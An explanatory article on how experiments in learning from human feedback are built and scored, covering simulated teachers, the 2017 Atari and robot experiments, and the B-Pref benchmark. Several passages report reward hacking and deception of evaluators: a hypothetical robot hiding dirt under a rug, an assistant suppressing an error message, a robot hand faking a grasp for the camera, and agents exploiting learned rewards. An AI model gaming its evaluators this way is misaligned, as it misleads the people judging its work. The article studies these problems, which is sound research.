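# Benchmarks for learning from human feedback: simulated teachers, task choice and what counts as success

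## How experiments in learning from human feedback are built and scored

Methods for learning from human feedback train AI systems on people's comparisons, ratings, demonstrations or replies instead of a reward function that a programmer writes in advance. Many of these methods come from work on robots and games, and the developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT now rely on them. Researchers compare the methods on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with an agreed way of scoring. In many benchmarks, a program gives the feedback instead of a person. The task comes with a reward function already written, and researchers use that same function to score the trained system.

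Methods for learning from human feedback exist because good reward functions are hard to write. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent earned the most reward by spinning its boat in a circle, while the boat caught fire and crashed into others. Anyone watching could see that the agent wasn't winning the race. Human feedback can train agents to do things that people recognise but can't easily specify. Success is also harder to measure on such tasks, because there is no good reward function to score the agent with.

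### Reward, policy and return

In reinforcement learning an agent moves through a series of time steps. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, meaning one game or one attempt at the task. Suppose a program pays 1 point for every step on which a robot keeps a pole upright. An episode of 500 steps then has a maximum return of 500, and a policy that drops the pole halfway earns about 250. Many researchers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

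$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, so the reward function defines the task. Anything its author forgot to include has no direct influence on what the agent learns.

### The preference-learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much later work with experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and reward at every step. The researchers therefore fitted a function to a small number of human judgements and used it to supply the reward.

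1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system stores what happens.
2. The system picks two segments, which are short clips of the agent's behaviour (one to two seconds each in the 2017 work), and shows them to a teacher. The teacher picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Declined pairs drop out of the data.
3. The system fits a reward model, a neural network that assigns a reward to each step, so that its scores predict the teacher's choices. Its output is the learned reward.
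4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much learned reward as possible.

The loop then repeats, which matters because a better policy produces behaviour that the teacher hasn't judged, and the reward model may be badly wrong about it. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Even so, the teachers needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

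In some methods, the teacher rates one segment at a time instead of comparing segments. The reward model then learns to reproduce the ratings, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring a segment grows exponentially with the segment's summed reward. If $\hat R(A)$ is the learned reward summed over segment A, then

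$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

If the reward model gives segment A a total of 3 and segment B a total of 2, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4)$, or about 73%. If A's total rises to 5, the chance becomes 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 103 and 102 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

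Fitting means reducing the penalty $-\log P$ for each choice the teacher made. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the teacher picks A and 1.31 if the teacher picks B. A choice of B therefore changes the two totals much more, lowering A's and raising B's.

The plain formula underestimates how often people make mistakes when the gap is large. At a gap of 10, it puts the chance of a "wrong" answer below one in 20,000. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

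*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that gives a theoretical reason to trust the loop. If the teacher sees everything that happens and chooses exactly as the formula says, the full set of choice probabilities determines the return of every course of behaviour, up to an added constant. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so comparisons are enough to find it under these two conditions, neither of which real teachers meet.

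### Simulated teachers

A simulated teacher is a program that answers the learner's questions in place of a person. The simplest kind is the oracle, which adds up the benchmark reward over each of the two segments and always picks the segment with the higher total. The benchmark reward is the reward function that the task's designers wrote, which papers often call "ground truth" or "true reward". The learner sees the oracle's choices but not the benchmark reward.

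Some researchers put the benchmark reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and draw the simulated teacher's answer at random from the resulting probabilities, so the teacher sometimes prefers the lower-reward option when the two are close. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) studies TAMER, a method in which a person scores the agent's actions. Its simulated teacher was a second agent that had already learned the task, with settings for how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was random.

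One reason to use simulated teachers is that human feedback takes a lot of time to collect. Muslimani and Taylor tested four existing algorithms with and without an addition, running each version five times on each of nine simulated robot tasks, for a total of 360 training runs. When they brought in people, a session of 1 to 1.5 hours covered one run of each of two algorithms on an easy task. At that rate, all 360 runs would have taken at least 180 hours of volunteers' time, and probably far more, because the harder tasks need more comparisons.

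In a study with only a few people, chance differences between them can be mistaken for differences between algorithms. The TAMER paper gives this as its reason for using a program as the teacher. Simulated feedback is also repeatable, since another laboratory can run the same teacher and get the same answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions this advantage alongside its low cost.

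The last advantage of simulated teachers is that they allow exact scoring. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark built around simulated teachers, point out that researchers have no access to a real person's reward function, so they can't look up how well an agent has satisfied that person. With a simulated teacher they can, because they have the reward function that produced its answers. *B-Pref* reports the normalised return, which is the return of the feedback-trained agent divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the benchmark reward. If the first earns 450 and the second 500, the normalised return is 0.9. It can exceed 1, since human judgements sometimes guide an agent better than the written reward does.

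The simulated teacher's answers and the final score are both computed from the task's reward, so the experiments need tasks whose reward is already known. Such tasks didn't need human feedback in the first place. Christiano and colleagues separated these tasks, where they could measure performance, from tasks without a known reward, where they could only ask people to watch and judge. They wrote of the second group that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful".

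Among tasks that have a reward, the requirement also favors those where rewards arrive often. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) observes that teachers based on the benchmark reward are poorly suited to tasks with rare rewards. A short segment of such a task contains few rewards or none, so comparing two segments provides little information. A person could still see, for example, that one robot was closer to the door than the other.

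### Three success criteria

A success criterion is the rule by which an experiment decides that the system has learned what was wanted. Three are in use, and papers don't always say which one they mean:

- **Benchmark reward.** The agent earns a high return under the function the task's designers wrote.
- **Teacher approval.** The teacher who gave the feedback likes the behaviour, on the evidence that teacher had.
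- **Informed approval.** The same teacher would still want the behaviour after learning more about what happened and what followed from it.

An invented example shows how the designers' reward, the owner's feedback and the owner's values can rank policies differently. A cleaning robot works in a room with ten patches of dirt. The designers' reward gives 1 point for each patch that ends up in the dustbin and counts nothing else. The owner gives feedback after watching clips from a ceiling camera. The owner also values each removed patch at 1 point, but would subtract 6 points for scraped varnish. There are three candidate policies. The hider pushes all ten patches under the rug. The scraper collects all ten but scrapes the varnish off the floor in plain view. The careful robot collects eight and leaves the two it can't reach without damage.

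| Policy | Benchmark return | Value to the owner, judging by the camera | Value to the owner, knowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hider | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Scraper | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful robot | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The scraper scores highest in the benchmark reward column, the hider in the column for the owner at the screen, and the careful robot in the column for the owner who lifts the rug. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an owner comparing clips of the hider and the careful robot would choose the hider about 88% of the time, so the reward model would learn to reward hiding dirt.

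If an oracle replaces the owner, it computes its answers from the dustbin count, so dirt hidden under the rug doesn't earn approval. It also never penalises damage to the varnish, because the designers left varnish out of the reward. The trained robot scrapes the floor and scores 10 out of 10. Teacher approval now equals benchmark reward by construction, and there is no informed approval because there is no owner to inform. The results would show neither the hidden dirt nor the ruined floor.

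Lang and colleagues formalise the hiding problem by distinguishing a behaviour's actual return from its apparent return, the return it appears to have to a teacher who sees only part of the scene. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the actual return (10 for the hider). They prove that when each situation always produces the same view, a learner with unlimited comparisons maximises the apparent return. If the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it must be inflating its apparent performance, giving up actual return to make a good impression, or both. Their example is a software assistant that tries to install a driver, fails, and suppresses the error message.

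*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a shopping chatbot with 200 human participants. In training, one version learned from feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulation of what the customer's decision led to. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for both. Each participant then shopped with one of the chatbots for an item that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. Participants rated the service, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item or return it.

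The experimenters also computed a "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an item that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
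| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Judged only by the first row, the chatbots would seem equal. On the other three measures the first chatbot is clearly worse, and its average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The written score and the informed rating agree in this study, but that is less reassuring than it looks, because the experimenters gave participants the requirement and then built the score around it. Participants had no other requirement that the score could miss.

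Informed approval is the criterion closest to what most people mean by success, but it isn't fully specified either, because someone has to decide what the teacher finds out and when. The television buyers learned whether the screen was 8K, but not whether they would still like the set a year later.

### How common the practice is

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of the studies that did, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants well enough to show whom the results might apply to. The 18 studies that reported how many people took part had between 4 and 143 participants, with a median of 19.

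Whether the share is "fewer than half" depends on how one paper is counted. The published list has 22 entries marked yes and 23 marked no, but a 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears under both. Counting it once, as a yes, makes the share exactly half. The survey also wasn't a random sample. Its authors searched by keyword and followed citations to two well-known papers, and they excluded unpublished preprints, purely theoretical work and anything on large language models. A yes also doesn't mean that a paper's main result came from human participants. Muslimani and Taylor's own paper would count as a yes because it had 16 participants, but most of its evidence comes from simulated teachers.

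Experiments without human participants are harder to count in neighbouring fields. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that work with people, but it includes only experiments with real participants, so it can't show how many others had none. Most of the experiments it found were pilots with fewer than 25 people. In language-model research, *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which models replace human participants in judging other models' answers.

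Current work on control tasks still uses simulated teachers. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its preference labels from a hidden reward function using the Bradley–Terry formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) needed an extra step to simulate a teacher. Its method requires preferences between imagined courses of behaviour, for which the benchmark reward is undefined, so the researchers first fitted a substitute function that ranks the imagined cases as the benchmark reward would, then used it to supply the preferences.

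Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, call the lack of human testing "alarming". Their main experiments still use simulated ratings, computed from the benchmark reward, but they added a study in which eight people rated clips of simulated robots. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark returns, whereas simulated ratings for such clips rarely differ. The researchers take this as a sign that people have preferences the benchmark reward doesn't capture. They still used the benchmark reward to score the agents trained on those people's ratings. Muslimani and Taylor had done the same in their earlier study, after telling their 16 volunteers that the clip with the higher-swinging pole was better.

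## Atari games and simulated robots: the 2017 experiments with human preferences

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from comparisons on eighteen tasks. Fifteen had a written reward function, which the researchers hid from the agents and then used to score them. The other three had none, so the researchers judged those agents from videos. Nearly all the measurements come from the fifteen tasks with reward functions, and later work copied that part of the design.

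### Tasks, teachers and instructions

Eight of the tasks used simulated robots. Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant had differently shaped bodies and had to move to the right. In Reacher, an arm had to bring its tip close to a target. The other two tasks were balancing a single pole and balancing a double pole. The seven Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

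People answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, taking three to five seconds on each comparison. Most were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, though one author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The researchers also ran the same training with an oracle that compared clips by their benchmark reward and rated them equal when the rewards matched. The oracle answered 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons on the robot tasks, and its runs on the games included some with 3,300 and some with 5,500. For reference, the researchers also trained agents directly on the benchmark reward, and they used that reward to score every run, including those with human teachers.

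The researchers told the contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and gave them a guide that defined "better" for each task. In Cheetah, the robot should run to the right as fast as possible. In Breakout, the agent should hit the ball, break the coloured blocks and keep the ball from falling off the screen. Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging the agent's play, and the researchers told them to ignore how many lives the agent had left.

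Most of these guidelines restate the benchmark reward in English. The runs with human teachers therefore tested whether contractors could pass on a goal that the researchers had given them and that was already written as code. Contractors were supposed to set aside any different ideas of good play, so teacher approval and benchmark reward were nearly the same thing in these fifteen tasks, even when the teacher was a person.

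### People against the oracle

On every simulated robot task, 700 labels were enough to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 from the oracle.

Ant was the exception, because people clearly beat the oracle there. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to compare speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. Standing up is a step towards walking, so this preference gave the agent credit for progress before it could walk, which is known as reward shaping. The benchmark reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

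In the Ant task, the researchers wrote the rule about standing upright, and a program could have applied it. They didn't run an oracle that put posture first and speed second, so the result may be due more to a better instruction than to human judgement.

Agents trained on 1,400 labels from the oracle did slightly better than agents trained on the benchmark reward. A conference reviewer of the paper found this "highly unexpected", since the oracle's answers contain nothing that isn't already in the reward, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Christiano and colleagues' main explanation was that the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the published version, they added that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration might be responsible. Whatever the cause, an agent trained on feedback can earn a higher benchmark score than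 one trained on the benchmark reward without any human insight, so a normalised return above 1 isn't good evidence of such insight.

The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on the oracle's labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. On Qbert, agents with human teachers never got past the first level. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch, a problem that doesn't affect the oracle.

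But in Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained by the contractors beat the one trained on the game's own reward. The agents learned with an algorithm called A3C, which explores by trying random actions, and random driving hardly ever overtakes another car. The game's own reward and the oracle therefore both gave the agent almost nothing to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

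That looks like a strong case for human teachers, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers weakens it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, switched to a different learning algorithm, DQN. They list its scores beside those from 2017, with an oracle as the teacher in both cases:

| Game | A3C, 5,500 oracle labels (2017) | DQN, 6,800 oracle labels (2018) |
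|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The two set-ups also differ in other ways, such as how they pick clips to compare, but the oracle's labels were free of errors in both columns, and the Enduro score still went from 0 to 1,600. The 2017 result therefore shows only that human labels did better than the oracle's with one particular algorithm. More generally, a benchmark score reflects the feedback, the reward model and the learning algorithm together, and separating their effects takes extra experiments.

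### One human run per task

Each human result in the 2017 paper comes from a single training run. The results for the oracle and for ordinary reinforcement learning are averages of five runs on the robots and three on the games. The paper also reports that training on a learned reward was less stable and varied more than training on the benchmark reward. If people appear half as efficient as the oracle on some robot, a reader can't tell from one run whether the difference is real or the run was unlucky. The Hopper curve is irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule.

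Cost only partly explains why each Atari game had a single run with human feedback. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. By that estimate, a second human run on all seven games would have cost about $250 in wages. It would also have required about 35 more hours of labelling, spread over each agent's training, and contractors already gave feedback at uneven rates.

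In the ablations, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time to see what it contributed. These experiments all used oracle labels instead of human ones, 700 per run on the robots and about 5,500 on the games. This is reasonable for testing some parts of the method, such as collecting labels throughout training. When all the oracle labels were collected at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. Labels from a human teacher would go out of date in the same way.

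For some design choices, it matters a lot whether the teacher is a person or an oracle. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of numerical scores mainly because people compare more consistently than they score. Its ablation tested comparisons against scores from an oracle that reported the exact reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, and neither format was consistently better on the games. But an oracle's scores are perfectly consistent, so the ablation couldn't test the reason for the choice. An oracle also can't test the reasoning behind clip length, because it needs no time to understand a clip, while people needed some time to understand even a very short one.

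### What the researchers took out of the tasks

The paper's appendix lists several seemingly minor changes to the standard tasks. These changes determined what an agent had to learn and what counted as having learned it.

One change was to cover the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Otherwise a reward model might learn to rely on the score and ignore the game. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) later showed in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that this can happen. They trained reward models directly on the rewards of two games with the score visible, then blurred parts of the picture to see which parts affected the output. The Breakout model responded to the ball. The Seaquest model responded mostly to the score display, and its predictions became much noisier once the researchers removed the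 score. The models differed because Seaquest updates its score at the moment of the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later.

A less obvious change concerned how episodes end. In the standard versions of many robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, and in Atari games it stops when the player runs out of lives. An agent that receives a positive reward at every step will then learn to stay alive, whatever the reward is for. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reward of +1 for each step survived is enough for a high score in Breakout. In such a task, a method that learned almost nothing from its teacher could still score well, because the rule for ending episodes already provides most of the information the agent needs.

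Christiano and colleagues therefore hid the endings. On the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. In the games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or the game restarted, and for every game except Pong they added a penalty for the end of a game to the reward that determined the oracle's answers. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, cites this choice as good practice and describes it as common but not universal. By default, the library does not allow several kinds of reward-learning algorithm to be trained on tasks whose episodes vary in length.

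The fix caused a new problem in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that must come up for air. When Ibarz and colleagues made the same change, their agents never learned to surface, because the extra time spent shooting was worth more than the small penalty for losing a game. Their agent scored 500, against 12,400 for a similar one trained on the game's true reward. They also blame the comparisons, which record that one clip is better but not by how much. Still, part of the gap comes from how the researchers changed the task rather than from the quality of the teacher.

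### The torque penalties

The standard robot tasks also subtract a penalty from the reward for large torques, which result from driving the joints hard. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty, reasoning that a person watching a video can't see torque, so a reward that includes it describes that person's preferences poorly.

The Cheetah task shows what was at stake. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation of the task's current version, gives the reward at each step as forward speed $v$ minus a cost for the torques $a_1$ to $a_6$ on the six joints, each between −1 and 1:

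$$r = v - 0.1\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_6^2)$$

Suppose one cheetah runs at 5.0 metres per second with every joint at full torque, and another runs at 4.7 metres per second with every joint at half torque. The torque penalty is 0.6 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so their rewards per step are 4.4 and 4.55. In a 1.5-second clip the first cheetah gets 45 centimetres further, so a contractor who follows the instructions picks it, but an oracle that includes the penalty picks the second.

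If the penalties had stayed, agents with human teachers would have lost points for doing exactly what the contractors had asked for. The reward model received the torques as input, so it could have learned the penalties from the oracle's answers, but human answers would have carried little information about them. The gap between people and the oracle would then have reflected carelessness, poor learning and missing information, with no way to tell them apart. Removing the penalties was sensible for a first test of whether the method worked.

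The owner of a real robot pays for electricity and worn joints, and might well prefer the second cheetah after learning what the first one costs to run. With the penalties in place, the benchmark reward could have stood in for this better-informed owner, and the experiment would have measured how much is lost when a teacher judges only what is on the screen. Lang and colleagues later formalised this problem of partial views. Without the penalties, the result shows only that people can teach a robot nearly as well as an oracle when the score leaves out running costs they can't see. Researchers who quote the 2017 robot results as evidence that people can replace a written reward should state that condition.

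### Three tasks with no reward function

For the remaining three tasks the researchers started from a goal in plain language.

- **Backflips.** The Hopper robot, a single jointed leg, learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.
- **Running on one leg.** The Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg, after 800 comparisons and also in under an hour.
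- **Keeping level.** The Enduro car learned to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them, after about 1,300 comparisons.

The researchers who invented the method and wrote the paper also gave all the feedback, and the success criterion was their own approval. They published videos of the results, but "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports no score, no count of completed flips and no ratings from outside viewers. This hardly matters for the backflip, since anyone can watch the video and see the robot flip. It matters more for Enduro, where the researchers write that the car stays almost exactly level with other cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode" but gets confused when the background changes. Counting the frames in which the car stayed level would have made that precise without requiring a reward function good enough to train on.

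Whether a task had "no reward function" also depended on how much effort went into writing one. The paper says it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for these behaviours, but the researchers did write one for the backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, says this took two hours and includes the code. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and a few other quantities, and it has no term for landing upright. The robot trained with this reward did flip, though the researchers found it "a lot less elegant" than the one they had trained with comparisons.

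If the backflip had been a sixteenth benchmark task, with that formula as its reward, the clumsy robot would probably have scored higher, because it had trained on the formula directly. The elegant robot's normalised return would have been below 1, and a reader of the results table would have concluded that human feedback had worked less well than the formula.

Evaluators judging from video can be misled, and the same blog post gives an example. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move into the camera's line of sight instead, which looked like a grasp on screen although the hand wasn't holding anything. There was no score to reveal the problem, so someone had to notice it. OpenAI then addressed it by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

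### How far the known-reward tasks can go

Christiano and colleagues knew that they had tested their method mostly on tasks that didn't require it. They defended using the standard tasks by saying that these "help us understand whether our method is effective".

That is a good defence if the aim is to test the algorithm. Because the agent doesn't train directly on the hidden reward, researchers can use it to detect when the agent is exploiting its reward model. Ibarz and colleagues froze some finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In three games the agents found loopholes, and the learned reward rose steeply as the game score collapsed. Anyone looking only at the learned reward would have thought training was going well. Failure on a known-reward task is also informative, because a method that can't learn Breakout from an oracle's answers is unlikely to learn it from a person's.

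Success on these tasks is limited evidence that the method can learn what people want. The robot rewards were simple functions of positions, distances and speeds, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" notes that a simpler reward model would have been enough for them. The contractors were also told what goals to teach. When a person wants something other than what the benchmark rewards, scoring by that reward counts the disagreement as bad teaching. Ibarz and colleagues met this problem in 2018, when human labels did clearly worse than a simulated oracle's in three of nine games. Their contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect in most games. In Pong and Breakout, the larger problem was that the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. The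 2017 guide to Breakout had listed hitting the ball first, so if the later contractors used the same guide, they may have been following instructions.

The 2017 experiments also had no agent that trained without feedback, so it's unclear how much the feedback taught. Burda and colleagues trained agents with only a curiosity reward, given for reaching situations they couldn't predict, and no signal when a game ended. Scores rose in most of the games they tried, and in some were comparable to those of agents trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues didn't use a curiosity reward, so this doesn't explain their results, but it makes a rising Atari score weak evidence that an agent has learned its teacher's goal.

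The Enduro experiments are more convincing evidence than any of the scores that human feedback shaped what the agent learned. The agent learned to overtake when people rewarded overtaking, and it mostly kept level with other cars when the authors rewarded that instead, which the game's own reward would never have taught it. The game was the same both times, so the difference in driving almost certainly came from the feedback.

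## B-Pref: simulated teachers that make mistakes

Unlike the contractors in the Atari experiments, an oracle never makes a mistake. An algorithm that learns well from perfect answers might learn badly from careless ones, and an experiment with an oracle can't reveal this. Lee and colleagues released B-Pref in November 2021 to test for it. They judged that real people were too slow for a benchmark and that a perfect teacher was unrealistic, so they wrote a simulated teacher whose faults researchers can switch on and adjust. Researchers still use it in 2026, often to make simulated experiments more realistic.

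### How SimTeacher answers a question

The program, SimTeacher, receives two segments and the benchmark reward of every step in them. It then works through four steps.

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches the skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no answer and the learner discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing good in either clip.
2. If the two totals differ by less than the tie threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls the segments equal.
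3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra settings, β and γ.
4. It swaps the answer with probability ε, to imitate a slip of the finger.

For segments of $H$ steps, the formula in the third step is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S(A)}}{e^{\beta S(A)} + e^{\beta S(B)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

The rationality constant β controls how closely the teacher's choice follows the reward. When β is 0, the teacher picks either segment with equal probability. When β is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and in the limit of infinite β the teacher always picks the segment with the higher $S$.

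The discount γ models a teacher's short memory. The last step of the segment has full weight, and each earlier step has γ times the weight of the step after it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount shrinks later rewards instead. With γ at 0.9, the last seven steps of a 50-step segment carry more than half the weight.

### Six teachers and four tasks

Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, five of which differ from the oracle in one setting each.

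| Teacher | Settings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Often wrong on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Wrong on one pair in ten, however clear |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above 0 | Gives no answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
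| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the segment |

The paper's appendix prints an error rate of 0 for Mistake, which would turn it into the oracle and is presumably a misprint.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal change during training, because a fixed number would mean different things on tasks with different reward scales. Both equal

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

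where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return. That is a tenth of what the agent now earns, on average, in a stretch as long as the segment. As the agent improves, Skip rejects clips that it would once have compared.

Two of the tasks involve walking, with a two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged one (Quadruped), and are scored by normalised return. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button (Button Press) or sweeps an object into a hole (Sweep Into). These are scored by success rate, the share of attempts that meet a written rule for completing the task. The arm tasks therefore use different functions for the feedback and the score, but the tasks' designers wrote both.

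Each run on the arm tasks used up to 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to answer 20,000 of them.

### One pair of segments, six answers

Suppose a walking robot's reward at each step is its speed in decimetres per second, and each segment lasts five steps. In segment A the robot slows to a halt, with rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 10. In segment B it starts from a standstill, with rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, for a total of 9.

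Early in training, the agent earns an average reward of 5 over five steps, so the threshold for Skip and Equal is 0.5. Much later it earns 120, and the threshold is 12.

| Teacher | Answer early in training | Answer late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A | A |
| Stoc | A with probability 73%, otherwise B | The same |
| Mistake | A with probability 90%, otherwise B | The same |
| Skip | A | No answer |
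| Equal | A | Tie |
| Myopic | B | B |

The Myopic teacher picks B because it multiplies the five rewards by 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which gives totals of about 7.3 for A and 8.0 for B.

Stoc's answers depend on the reward units. If the designers had measured speed in metres per second, the totals would be 1.0 and 0.9, and Stoc would pick B 48% of the time instead of 27%. The other five teachers would answer as before. Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds to each task's reward scale but set β to 1 throughout, so the same Stoc teacher could be close to an oracle on one task and close to a coin toss on another. Performance drops with Stoc on two tasks may therefore reflect different amounts of noise.

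### What the learners did with imperfect answers

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. PrefPPO is their updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE, which three of them had published earlier, recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. With both algorithms, the agent first explored without feedback so that the teacher would have varied behaviour to compare. The researchers ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers.

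PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most of the tests. Both learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose answers are never wrong, but both often learned poorly from Mistake and Stoc.

The trouble with Stoc is notable because Stoc draws its answers from the same formula that both algorithms use to fit their reward models. In theory, unlimited answers from Stoc would reveal more than unlimited answers from the oracle, since the frequency of each choice shows how large the gap in reward is. With a few hundred or a few thousand answers, the randomness evidently hurts more than this information helps.

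The Mistake teacher causes a different problem. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a robotics method on both teachers, points out that Mistake gets both easy and hard comparisons wrong, so it produces labels that no reward function can explain. Lee and colleagues tried to protect PEBBLE from wrong labels by softening every label, so that the reward model never treated an answer as certain. This barely helped on the Walker task with the Mistake teacher.

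On Quadruped, the learners did better with Equal and Skip than with the oracle. Lee and colleagues don't explain this, but Equal probably helps because it discourages the reward model from exaggerating trivial differences. The oracle prefers one segment even when the two totals are nearly equal, and the reward model can then always reduce its penalty by widening the predicted gap. A tie label instead trains it to predict similar totals. It is less obvious why Skip helps, since it only removes data. These results show that an oracle doesn't set an upper limit on how useful feedback can be. Replacing a person with an oracle can make an algorithm look better, because the oracle never makes mistakes, or worse, because it never declines to choose.

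B-Pref also allows comparisons that would be expensive with people. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of selecting the pairs to show the teacher. On Quadruped, choosing the pairs on which the learner's predictions were most uncertain worked best, even though Equal marked more of those pairs as ties. People might take longer to judge such pairs, but the experiment couldn't measure this because SimTeacher needs no more time for a difficult pair than for an obvious one.

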